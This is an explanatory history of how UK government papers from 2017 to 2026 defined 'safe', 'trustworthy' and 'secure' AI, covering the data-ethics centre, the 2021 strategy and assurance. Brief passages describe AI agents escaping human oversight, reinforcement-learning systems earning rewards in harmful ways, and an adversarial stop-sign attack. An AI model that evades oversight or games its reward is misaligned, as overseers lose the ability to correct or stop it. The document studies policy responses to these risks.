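# What UK government documents have meant by AI safety, 2017 to 2026

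## The documents, the departments and the words

Since 2017 UK governments have promised "safe" artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that learn from data to predict, recommend, decide or write. The word "safe" has covered several aims. In 2017 and 2018 ministers mostly used it to mean fair and open handling of data. In 2023 they used it to mean protection from the dangers of the most capable models. In February 2025 they replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of the government's main AI testing body. In autumn 2026 they warned of AI systems that escape human oversight.

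These meanings overlapped in time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI regulation, dates British concern about catastrophic risks from AI to around 2012, when regulators and legislators were discussing bias and discrimination. An early document that leaves out catastrophe therefore reflects what its writers thought worth acting on, since people in Britain were already raising that concern. To read such a document well, it helps to know how much weight it carries, who was in office and what its key words ordinarily mean.

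### Kinds of document and their weight

Nearly all the promises about safe AI appear in documents that are not law. *Publications*, the government's handbook for staff who publish on GOV.UK, reserves the label "statutory guidance" for guidance that the relevant users must follow. That label does not cover reviews, strategies, white papers, consultation responses, summit declarations, press releases or letters. These documents matter because ministers use them to set up public bodies, allocate money and direct officials, and because Parliament and the press can hold ministers to them.

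An independent review has the weakest claim to be government policy, because ministers commission it from outsiders and then choose which recommendations to accept. Strategies and white papers are the government's own work, and the GOV.UK handbook classes both as "policy papers", which explain the government's position. A strategy sets aims for several years. A white paper is meant to be closer to legislation. UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines white papers as policy documents with "proposals for future legislation", sometimes with a draft bill attached. This definition only loosely fits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Seger (2024) notes in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* that ministers issued its principles without statutory force and left legal duties for later.

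Ministers formally present the more important papers to Parliament as Command Papers, which gives them standing but no legal force. According to The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, this numbered series dates back to the mid-nineteenth century and includes white papers, major strategies, responses to consultations and independent reviews likely to attract wide interest. The AI white paper is number 815. The government's reply to comments on it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), is number 1019.

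A consultation asks the public about a plan. *Choose a content type*, another page of the GOV.UK handbook, describes it as a document "requiring collective agreement across government". The government's response is often more informative than the plan, because officials have to write down the objections. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), for example, drew on more than 100 replies to a 12-week consultation about a new advisory body. Some businesses had complained of too much "ethics" and too little "innovation". Charities and academics feared that a body close to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. The department made what it called "limited changes".

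The commitment to give the Centre a legal basis weakened between the same two papers. In June 2018, ministers promised in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) to seek one "as soon as possible". By November the wording was "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time.

Summit declarations are agreed with other countries but are much weaker than treaties. Under the procedure described in UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification. Non-binding agreements between states make only political commitments, and ministers need not notify Parliament of them. The declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is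 one of these non-binding agreements. O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, calls it voluntary and without "legislative teeth". It can still matter politically, since both the United States and China agreed to it.

Press releases take the least time to produce of these documents and go out of date the soonest. The GOV.UK handbook's page on *News articles* tells staff to change them only to correct errors, because they record the government's position "at a particular moment in time". They are therefore good evidence of what ministers wanted to emphasise that day, but poor evidence of settled policy.

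Published letters need more careful reading, because the writer may not speak for the government. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office released a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's AI testing body, had written to the prime minister the day before. Such a letter gives the Institute's advice, which becomes policy only if ministers adopt it.

In *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd and others) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered which statements count as "Government policy" under the Planning Act 2008. Opponents of a third runway argued that remarks by two ministers, together with the UK's ratification of the Paris climate agreement, amounted to policy that the transport secretary had to address. The court disagreed, holding that the phrase refers to carefully formulated written statements that departments have cleared across government.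 At the very least, a statement must be "clear, unambiguous, and devoid of relevant qualification". The court said a looser test would set a "bear trap" for civil servants, who would have to track every ministerial remark. The ruling concerns one phrase in one Act, so it does not settle the status of AI papers, but it is a sensible basis for giving a white paper much more weight than a minister's quotation in a press release.

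### Governments and departments

A new prime minister can also drop the strategy in a predecessor's policy paper without repealing anything, and six prime ministers have held office since the start of 2017. GOV.UK now puts a banner on older policy papers naming the government that issued them.

| Prime minister | Party | In office | Where AI policy sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | Conservative | July 2016 to July 2019 | Business and culture departments |
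| Boris Johnson | Conservative | July 2019 to September 2022 | Business and culture departments |
| Liz Truss | Conservative | September to October 2022 | Business and culture departments |
| Rishi Sunak | Conservative | October 2022 to July 2024 | Business and culture departments, then DSIT from February 2023 |
| Keir Starmer | Labour | July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham | Labour | Since 20 July 2026 | Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |

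For the first six years, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy shared the subject with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Office for AI, a team of civil servants, coordinated the work. Seger dates the team to 2021, but the culture department was already describing it in June 2018. The arrangement suited the concerns of the time, since the first department was responsible for industry and the second for data and online life.

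Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 and gave it responsibility for AI policy, science and telecoms. On 20 July 2026, the day Burnham took office, Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported those leaders' alarm at the department's expected end. Two days later the government confirmed the abolition in its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and digital services, went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute were to move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government.

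A second official page gives a slightly different location for the Institute. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release of 24 July, says in its only sentence on the Institute that it is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are consistent, because this new Office houses 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. It also houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The Taskforce's remit is better public services and economic growth.

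Kanishka Narayan became AI minister, in a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department (Government Technology, *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*). He attends Cabinet but is not a full Cabinet minister (Tech Policy Press, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

Dunlop criticises the reform in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank. She argues that AI is an "ill-defined policy area" and that DSIT could at least consider it as a whole. She describes most of the change as a return to the arrangements before 2023. The exception is AI policy, which used to be in the business and culture departments and has now moved to the centre of government. Being closer to the prime minister may give AI policy more force, but the move also leaves AI safety and online safety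 under different ministers.

### Ordinary words and technical terms

"Safe" in everyday English means free from danger, or unlikely to cause harm. The word alone leaves out who is safe or from what, and the listener normally infers this from context. For example, a safe toy is safe for a child, and a safe investment is safe from loss.

"Responsible" describes people who take care or who must answer for what happens. Software can do neither, so "responsible AI" is shorthand for the conduct of those who build and use it. "Trustworthy" means deserving of trust, which is different from being trusted, because people often trust what does not deserve it. Calling a product trustworthy implies that someone could check it and would find the trust deserved.

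"Frontier AI" means roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so the same model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

"Security" usually means protection from people who intend harm, while "safety" also covers accidents and faults, such as a cracked rung on a ladder. Since 2025, UK officials have used "AI security" in a broader sense, to cover risks from AI that have security consequences, such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. Elsewhere the term more often means protecting AI systems themselves from attack.

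A foundation model is a model that developers train on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Seger gives the example of GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, testers might record how far a model gets in breaking into a practice computer network. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability, since a very able model can be badly aligned.

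Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Poor alignment can cause it. The concern is greatest for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Four questions

People who promise "safe AI" leave open which systems they mean, which harm they fear, whom they want to protect from it and who has to act, so two promises in the same words can differ on all four points.

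When ministers set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, Computer Weekly gave one of its roles as promoting "safe, ethical and innovative use of data". The government's press release that November, *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, used the same adjectives in a different order: "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data and AI". Neither defines these adjectives, but the June 2018 consultation mostly explains what they meant.

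The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport considered any use of data and AI by organisations, from targeted advertising to automated trading. It wrote that it was often the applications, "not the technologies themselves", that needed governing. Its examples of harm were manipulation of what people buy and read, job applications rejected without explanation, unfairness in criminal justice, and a handful of companies holding vast stores of data. It wanted to protect citizens and consumers, and it also considered businesses, which stood to lose if the public lost confidence. The Centre would only advise, leaving action to government, existing regulators and the organisations using the data.

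Once the blanks are filled, nearly all the protections fall under "ethical". "Innovative" stands for the interests of business and the economy rather than any protection, and the department thought ethics would serve those interests by building trust. It also wrote of an "ethical imperative" to avoid constraining innovation through regulation, so "ethical" could itself be used to argue for innovation. "Safe" adds very little, because none of the examples is an accident, a physical injury or an attack.

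Eight years later the answers are all quite different, and "safe" in 2018 was not an early version of the 2026 meaning. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, covers frontier models and autonomous agents. It lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the harms, and hospitals and utilities among the services that need protection. Narayan placed a duty directly on AI companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

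Government statements about safety are sometimes unspecific. DSIT's stated purpose, as Government Technology quotes it, included ensuring that "new and existing technologies are safely developed and deployed across the UK". That covers every technology, mentions no harm and doesn't specify what anyone other than the department has to do.

### Why word counts mislead

Yearly counts of each word depend on the length and genre of the documents, which limits their use as a quicker way to follow the change. A long strategy will contain more of almost any word than a two-page declaration. Dividing by length helps with this, but not with differences in genre. A consultation response restates the original proposals before answering them, so the same phrases are counted twice. Press releases repeat their headline message in quotations from ministers.

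Stock phrases distort word counts more. The June 2018 consultation uses the word "safe" four times from the foreword to the end of the chapter on the Centre's role, each time in the phrase "safe and ethical innovation", so a single drafting choice accounts for all four uses. Speakers also repeat stock phrases in later years. In May 2024 the technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons in the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) debate that countries at Bletchley had agreed AI should be "safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". A count would record those four words under 2024, although diplomats had settled on them in 2023.

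Names distort word counts even more. Every mention of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation adds one "ethics" and one "innovation", whatever the sentence is about. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), a short staffing notice, uses "security" thirteen times in its main text and "safety" three times. But nine of the thirteen are part of the Institute's name or Leung's new job title, and wherever officials or ministers describe her field, they call it "AI safety and security".

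A count also misses dangers that officials describe in other terms. The October 2026 passage on hospitals, utilities and AI systems that evade human oversight contains neither "safe" nor "safety". A search of the culture department's papers for "safety", meanwhile, returns a lot about social media, because that department now runs online safety policy.

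## Safe and ethical use of data, 2017 to 2018

Theresa May's ministers turned to AI to raise the UK's weak productivity, and added a promise of safety to a growth plan already under way. The UK government's *Industrial Strategy* (2017), a white paper published that November, set out the economic case. The business secretary, Greg Clark, wrote in its foreword that some British businesses and places had productivity "well below what can be achieved", and that leaving the European Union made it "even more important" to prepare for new industries. A chart of output per hour in 2016 showed the UK behind Germany, France, the United States and Italy.

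Ministers responded with four "Grand Challenges", areas of technology in which they thought the UK could lead the world: AI and data, clean growth, transport, and the needs of an ageing society. They wrote that "an industrial strategy that avoids risk is no industrial strategy at all", meaning the risk that the state might back technologies that fail.

### A review of how to grow an industry

Ministers had already promised a review of the AI industry in March 2017. They gave the job to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. The result was *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*. According to Silicon UK, Hall and Pesenti wanted the country to become "the best place in the world for businesses developing and deploying AI".

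*Recommendations of the review* (2017), published by the UK government, lists 18 recommendations by Hall and Pesenti. Three concern access to data, six the supply of skills, three research and six the uptake of AI. None contains the words "safe", "ethical" or "responsible". The word "trust" appears only in the first, which proposes "Data Trusts", described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for sharing data between the organisations that hold it and those that want to build AI with it. The exchanges should be "secure and mutually beneficial", and the trust they require is mostly between company lawyers and data managers.

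One recommendation comes closer to protecting the public. Hall and Pesenti asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to develop a framework for explaining AI systems' decisions, "to improve transparency and accountability".

The review's limited remit partly explains its silence on safety. It excluded robotics, and with it most of the machines that could physically hurt someone. In the House of Lords in April 2018, the Labour peer Lord Stevenson raised a suggestion that ministers had also discouraged Hall and Pesenti from looking at the school curriculum (Hansard, 2018). Lord Ashton, replying for the government, neither confirmed nor denied it. The review was also unlikely to dwell on reasons for slowing down, because it was about how to grow AI companies and the head of one had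 co-written it.

### Where "safe and ethical" came from

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's June 2018 consultation on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation set out the origins of the idea for an ethics body, which Hall and Pesenti had not proposed. The Conservatives had made a commitment on data ethics in their 2017 manifesto. The Royal Society and the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society and a House of Commons committee had all called for a new body to oversee data or its ethics. The Chancellor promised money for the Centre in the autumn Budget of 2017.

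The phrase "safe and ethical" appeared in the government's industrial strategy white paper that same month. Osborne Clarke's *UK government unveils new industrial strategy tackling the four grand challenges*, a law firm's summary of the white paper, lists four priorities for AI and data. Three were economic: keeping the UK a global centre for innovation, spreading AI through business and improving the nation's skills. The fourth was to make the UK the world leader in "safe and ethical use of AI".

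Public arguments over data made such a promise hard to avoid. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that an arrangement between the NHS and Google's AI company DeepMind had broken data privacy rules, and Silicon UK mentioned the ruling in its report on the Hall-Pesenti review. In March 2018, while a new Data Protection Bill was going through Parliament, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Ministers were already concerned about public opinion before the ruling and the revelations. *Data*, a chapter of the UK government's Digital Strategy of March 2017, includes the aim of "improving public confidence in its use" in its full title. It also cites a forecast that data would add up to £241 billion to the economy between 2015 and 2020.

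The UK government brought all this together in its *AI Sector Deal*, published on 26 April 2018. A sector deal was a set of joint commitments by government and an industry, and this one included up to £950 million of support. The *AI Sector Deal* repeated the white paper's priority, but referred to "the safe and ethical use of data" where Osborne Clarke had written "AI". Ministers used the two words as if they were interchangeable. In the same bullet point, they promised to strengthen the country's cybersecurity.

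The deal uses "safe" most precisely when it discusses data sharing. Ministers promised to work with industry on "safe, secure and equitable data transfer such as Data Trusts". They explained that some of the most valuable data could not be open to all because it was personal, commercially sensitive or critical to the nation. "Trust and cultural concerns" also discouraged organisations from sharing it. Safe transfer meant that only people entitled to use the data would receive it. Lord Ashton told the Lords that the Centre would "unlock the usefulness" of such data while protecting its commercial value and, "most importantly, keeping people's data secure".

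The word "responsible" rarely appears in documents from this period. Ministers used it when describing guidance that industry bodies were preparing on the "effective and responsible use of AI by businesses", so the duty fell on the firms that bought or built the systems.

### The Lords committee and weapons

Ten days before the deal, a House of Lords select committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee took a wider view of harm than ministers did and proposed five principles for a voluntary code across all sectors. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and not weaken people's data rights or privacy. Citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

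That last principle concerns bodily injury and, in part, machines acting on their own. The committee followed it with a complaint that the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, a standard hardly any weapon would meet. It asked for a definition closer to those of other countries, but the government declined in its reply that June. The peers also thought a general AI law inappropriate at that stage.

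Lord Stevenson pointed out in the debate recorded by Hansard that ministers had not mentioned the committee's work in the Sector Deal or in the statement announcing it. Lord Ashton said that the report had come out too recently and that a response would follow. Lord Clement-Jones mainly pressed for more ambition, with more doctoral places, faster broadband and easier visas. On risk, he spoke of the need to "retain and build public trust" and asked about data monopolies and people's right to an explanation of automated decisions, but he did not mention weapons.

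The four texts compare as follows.

| Text | Systems in view | Harm | Who needs protection | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall-Pesenti review, October 2017 | AI for business, research and public services | Insecure exchanges of data, unexplained decisions | Organisations sharing data, people subject to decisions | Government, industry, universities, the data regulator |
| Industrial Strategy, November 2017 | AI and data across the economy | Mainly falling behind other countries; "safe" left general | Workers, businesses, regions | Government in partnership with business |
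| Lords report, April 2018 | AI in general, weapons included | Unfair or unintelligible decisions, loss of privacy, injury, deception | Citizens | Developers under a voluntary code, regulators, government |
| AI Sector Deal, April 2018 | AI that learns from large stores of data | Exposure or misuse of personal and commercial data | Individuals and the organisations holding data | The new Centre as adviser, data holders, the data regulator |

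### Safety and public confidence

The papers on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation offer good, though not conclusive, evidence that "safe" in these years simply meant "acceptable to the public". Matt Hancock, then culture secretary, wrote in the foreword to the June 2018 consultation that "trust in data underpins a strong digital economy". The consultation argued that stronger ethical guidelines would make people trust the technology, and that this trust would drive growth and make the UK one of the most attractive places for data-driven businesses to invest. It warned that if government failed to fill gaps in the rules, it would "risk losing confidence amongst the public" and hold businesses back.

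The instructions for choosing projects are more revealing than the forewords because they determined what the Centre would work on. Officials at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wanted it to deal with short-term issues, particularly those "causing public anxiety or holding back valuable innovation". In the government response of November 2018, the department's first test for a project was its effect on "innovation and public trust in the ethical use of data and AI". An issue that caused serious harm without alarming anyone would have scored badly on that test, unless officials classed it as urgent or as a long-term challenge.

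Lord Stevenson made the same argument from the opposition benches, saying the plans would work for the economy "only if people trust that their data will not be abused".

In 2018 "safe" mostly meant secure and proper handling of data, and public confidence was the chief reason ministers gave for wanting it. They wanted confidence because they wanted adoption, and they expected to earn it by keeping records secure, explaining decisions and reducing bias. These things matter whether or not anyone notices them. For example, a patient whose hospital hands over her records unlawfully is wronged even if she never hears of it.

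Several passages in the Sector Deal do not fit even this broader reading. The clearest example is the £93 million that the UK government set aside for robots and AI in nuclear and offshore energy, space and deep mining, to support "safer working practices for people in extreme environments". The AI is meant to protect workers such as miners and engineers from injury by keeping them away from the dangers of the mine or the reactor. Ministers did not suggest that the robots themselves might be dangerous.

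Ministers also did not address this point when discussing self-driving vehicles, which can hurt people. The deal lists £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles alongside its main package. Ministers said that testing these vehicles would require good three-dimensional data on roads and obstacles, and gave this as a reason to release more mapping data.

Military use of autonomous systems appears only once, in a list of foreign firms investing in the UK, and is presented favourably. Ministers described Beyond Limits, a Californian company whose software NASA and the US military had used for "fully autonomous systems that can 'think outside the box'". The software could handle new situations with little or no data. In 2018 ministers treated this capacity for independent action as a selling point, but by 2026 they were warning about AI agents that act outside human oversight.

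Under the heading of transparency, the consultation on the Centre asked "when and to what extent we should retain human control over decision-making". Officials were thinking of recommendations that nobody could explain, and of whether a person should make certain decisions instead. Their question implies that people could always take the decision back, so it has little in common with the later fear of losing control, despite the similar wording.

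The documents contain almost nothing about longer-term danger. Officials wanted the Centre to anticipate "longer term issues emerging on the horizon" but named none. The organisations that replied to the consultation included DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-based institute where some researchers studied long-term risks from AI. Officials' summary of the replies lists requests for work on data monopolies, predictive policing, political campaigning and biased recruitment, but does not mention catastrophic risk. Either no respondent pressed the issue or officials did not think it worth recording.

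### Three new bodies

The Sector Deal created the first AI policy institutions. The AI Council brought together people from industry and universities to advise ministers and help carry out the deal. The Office for AI served as the Council's secretariat. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the Office's mission was "to drive responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies". Neither body was responsible for finding or stopping dangerous systems.

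The practical meaning of "safe and ethical" therefore depended on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In the Sector Deal, ministers gave the Centre the task of "ensuring safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation". A year later, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* described its task as giving "independent, expert advice" on the measures needed for "safe, ethical and innovative uses" of AI and data. The second description is the accurate one, because the Centre could only advise. Officials acknowledged in the June 2018 consultation that the Centre might one day need a legal power to request evidence.

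The Centre was also not very independent at the start. It began as an advisory committee of the culture department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the culture secretary for its performance and had to agree each year's work programme with him. Its terms of reference required it to give impartial advice and to consider "the UK's attractiveness as a place to invest" in data-driven technologies.

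Ministers strengthened some of the terms after the consultation. They promised to respond to the Centre's recommendations within six months, instead of once a year as first proposed, and agreed to lay its annual report before Parliament. Other edits narrowed the Centre's role. The June draft included setting "high-level ethical principles for the deployment of data and AI" among its possible tasks, but the November version did not. The November version also replaced helping to develop legal frameworks for the ethical use of data and AI with assessing frameworks for sharing data. The department gave no specific reason for either change, but both moved the Centre further from writing rules and closer to making data easier to share.

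In its first two commissions, which suited the concerns of 2018, ministers asked it to study how companies use data to shape what people see online and whether algorithms make biased decisions. These were real problems with identifiable victims, and advice on them could help regulators. This work was very different from testing whether an AI model was dangerous in itself.

The government never gave the Centre the legal footing it had promised. Most people who replied to the consultation had supported the idea, and the department had called it "the most effective way to secure its long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness". Because the Centre had no Act of Parliament behind it, ministers could reshape it at will. They disbanded its advisory board in September 2023. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had taken over the Centre, renamed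 it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By then it worked largely on assurance, which means checking whether AI systems do what their makers claim. The new name dropped "ethics" and was close to the Office for AI's mission since 2018, with "adoption" in place of "uptake". The unit was now openly part of the department, which Andy Burnham's government abolished in July 2026.

The other two bodies had lost their original purpose sooner. Hall told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that "there is no council anymore". She had heard that the Office for AI had grown a great deal, but said it was "focused largely on organising the summit at the moment". This was the Bletchley Park summit on the dangers of the most capable models.

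## Trustworthy AI and assurance, 2019 to 2025

In 2018 ministers wanted the public to have confidence in AI. From 2019 officials and their advisers asked what evidence would justify that confidence. They came to treat safety as a set of qualities that engineers could test, and then looked for someone to run the tests and report the results to the people relying on a system. "Trustworthy" became the usual word for a system that passed, though "safe and ethical" was still used.

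### Safety in the Turing guide

Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) is guidance for public sector teams that build or buy AI. The Alan Turing Institute published it after working on it with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service. The title lists ethics and safety separately, and the guide gives safety, meaning whether the machine works properly, its own chapter. But that chapter falls under "sustainability", one of four principles in the guide's ethical framework, so safety is also part of ethics. Bias and unexplained decisions, which dominated the 2018 papers, fall mainly under the other three principles, which are fairness, accountability and transparency.

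Leslie breaks safety down into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Accuracy is the proportion of examples for which a model gives the correct output. Reliability means the system behaves exactly as its designers intended. A secure system protects its information from tampering and exposure, and stays available to authorised users, even under attack. A robust system keeps working accurately in harsh conditions, including attacks, operators' mistakes and goals it has learned badly.

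In one of Leslie's examples, an attacker changes a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign, too slightly for a person to notice, and a model identifies it as a speed limit sign with very high confidence. A model that scores very well on ordinary photographs could therefore still cause a self-driving car to crash.

Leslie also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward its designers have defined. Such a system may earn the reward in a way that harms people, because nobody foresaw that behaviour and ruled it out. Leslie recommends long simulations, continuous monitoring, systems whose decisions people can interpret, and built-in ways for a human to override the system or shut it down. These precautions resemble those that officials discussed in 2026, but Leslie was advising departments on individual projects, well before general-purpose AI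 agents existed.

Leslie made the project team responsible for assessing its own work against the four qualities at every stage and for logging the results so that others could review them. Nobody outside the team had to approve the system before launch.

### Trust in the National AI Strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021 under Boris Johnson, set out a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its first pillar was government investment in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI companies need, and its second was spreading AI to every sector and region. The third was governance, where ministers aimed for "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

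That sentence refers to trust in the British system of rules. Elsewhere ministers aimed to make Britain the "most trustworthy jurisdiction" in which to develop and use AI, which is a harder standard to meet than being trusted. They used both words without comment. In both cases they expected confidence to bring investment and adoption, as their predecessors had in 2018.

Ministers still listed bias, weak accountability and loss of privacy among the harms of AI, but they added threats to "human agency" and "physical, economic and financial harms". They wanted to protect the public and consumers, and they left the work to existing regulators for the time being. They acknowledged that this could produce contradictory demands and leave some problems that no regulator covered. In a white paper due in early 2022, they would decide whether to keep this arrangement, remove some existing burdens or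 add rules that applied across sectors.

Ministers also began to treat safety as one part of trustworthiness, and both as matters for evidence. They wrote that to know whether AI systems are "safe, fair or are otherwise trustworthy", people need to measure and evaluate them and communicate the results.

### The passage on general intelligence

Ministers wrote near the end of the Strategy that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They had acknowledged earlier in the document that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said that concern about "AI safety and non-human-aligned systems" was not confined to the fringes of the field.

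"AI safety" in these lines means protection from systems with the wrong aims. In the same chapter, ministers promised the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI in public services, which is a largely unrelated sense of safety. Nothing in the document marks the difference, but ministers did rank the two by saying that their "first focus" was on the effects of systems that already existed.

The Strategy attached real but modest actions to the passage. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including an assessment of government's technical expertise. Officials would also work with the national security agencies, the armed forces and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary of key actions at the front of the Strategy gave government six months to establish "horizon scanning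 functions", meaning staff who watch for new developments, to increase its awareness of AI safety. It listed the work on catastrophic risk in the column for the next 12 months and beyond.

These were all promises to investigate. Ministers set no budget for them and placed no duty on the companies that might build such systems. People who already worried about catastrophic risk still noticed the passage. *UK's new 10 year National AI Strategy, released today*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, picked out the strategy's action points on safety.

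Ten months later, ministers published their first progress report, *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (UK Government, 2022). It lists a transparency standard for algorithms in government, a pilot hub for technical standards, and new visas and scholarships, among many other measures. It does not mention general intelligence, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk. In a law firm's commentary, *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, Whittaker found it generally hard to match the results in the Action Plan to the actions in the Strategy.

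Officials may have acted without reporting it, as often happens in work with the security agencies, but the public could not tell whether they had met the six-month deadline. Ministers took a visible step in March 2023, when they used their white paper on regulation to announce a central function for monitoring AI risks, as Seger records. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that in 2021 regulatory attention remained mainly on bias, transparency and jobs, with catastrophic risk left to future work, and the Action Plan supports that reading.

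### The 2021 roadmap, step by step

The Strategy's promise on assurance fared much better. Ministers had committed to a roadmap within three months, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published it on 8 December 2021. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) had already argued that regulators, developers, executives and frontline users needed to check that AI tools worked as expected and "demonstrate this to others". Many of them lacked the information or specialist knowledge to do so.

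CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) is a short paper for decision makers, and an extended version gives the reasoning. It starts by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, because people risk harm if they trust a faulty system and lose the benefits of a sound one if they distrust it. CDEI wanted "justified trust", where people rely on a system because it deserves it. This corrected a weakness in the 2018 papers, in which officials had often judged which problems mattered by how anxious the public was.

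Executives need evidence about an AI system before they buy or deploy it. Frontline staff need to know what results to expect from it, regulators need to know whether it complies with the law, and people affected by its decisions need to understand enough to exercise their rights. The developer knows the most about the system but benefits from a favourable assessment, so CDEI wanted independent firms to supply much of the evidence.

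This model of assurance came from accounting. An assurance engagement involves a responsible party, a practitioner who examines that party's claims and a user who relies on the findings. It also requires an agreed subject, criteria to judge it by, enough good evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a company wants to buy software that sifts job applications. The developer is the responsible party. An outside auditor tests whether the software rejects women more often than similarly qualified men, using a measure that the buyer accepts, and the buyer reads the auditor's conclusion before signing the contract.

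CDEI described a range of techniques, most of them already on sale or in use somewhere.

| Technique | What the assessor does | Example in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Considers likely effects on people before a system is in use | A mandatory Canadian government questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation |
| Bias audit | Examines inputs and outputs for unfair differences | Etiq AI's software for insurers, lenders and technology firms |
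| Compliance audit | Checks an organisation against its own policies, regulations or the law | ForHumanity's audit rules, each with a yes-or-no answer |
| Certification | Attests independently that a product, organisation or person has met a standard | A certificate from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute |
| Performance testing | Measures results against set benchmarks | Fiddler's continuous monitoring of models |
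| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement | Imandra's automated reasoning engine |

The right technique depends on how well the assessor can measure the quality in question. A mathematical proof can show that a system meets a precise requirement, but not that its decisions are fair. Impact assessments can address vaguer questions, but they rely on judgement.

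Testing shows whether a system meets its requirements, but those requirements may be wrong. Leslie's definition of reliability has the same limit. CDEI pointed out that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing. For example, a passenger barrier that closes exactly when its designers intended can still trap someone if the designers chose the wrong moment. Assessors therefore have to look at a system's purpose and setting as well as its test scores.

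CDEI wanted to turn these techniques into a market. Early customers mostly bought assurance to protect their reputations, but the Centre expected buyers and regulators to ask for more evidence, and foreign laws, such as the European Union's planned AI Act, to require it. Most companies would lack the skills to produce this evidence and would hire specialists. Technical standards would let customers compare the specialists' findings, and accreditation bodies would "check the checkers". Regulators would turn their concerns into requirements that assessors could test. Better evidence would make more organisations willing to adopt AI, which would increase demand for assurance.

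CDEI hoped for a thriving AI assurance market by the end of 2026. It compared this market with British cybersecurity, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to national output. In his foreword, technology minister Chris Philp looked forward to a "new multi-billion pound industry" and called assurance "a market-based complement to more formal regulation". A year later, CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) described assurance as a key part of getting "light-touch and pro-innovation governance" right. Evidence from the market was meant to reduce the need for heavier rules.

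### "Safe" and "responsible" in the armed forces

The Ministry of Defence used much of this vocabulary for a very different purpose in its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. "Ambitious" comes first because the ministry wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The Action Plan presented the policy as an addition to the ministry's "robust and long-standing approach to legal, ethical and safety issues".

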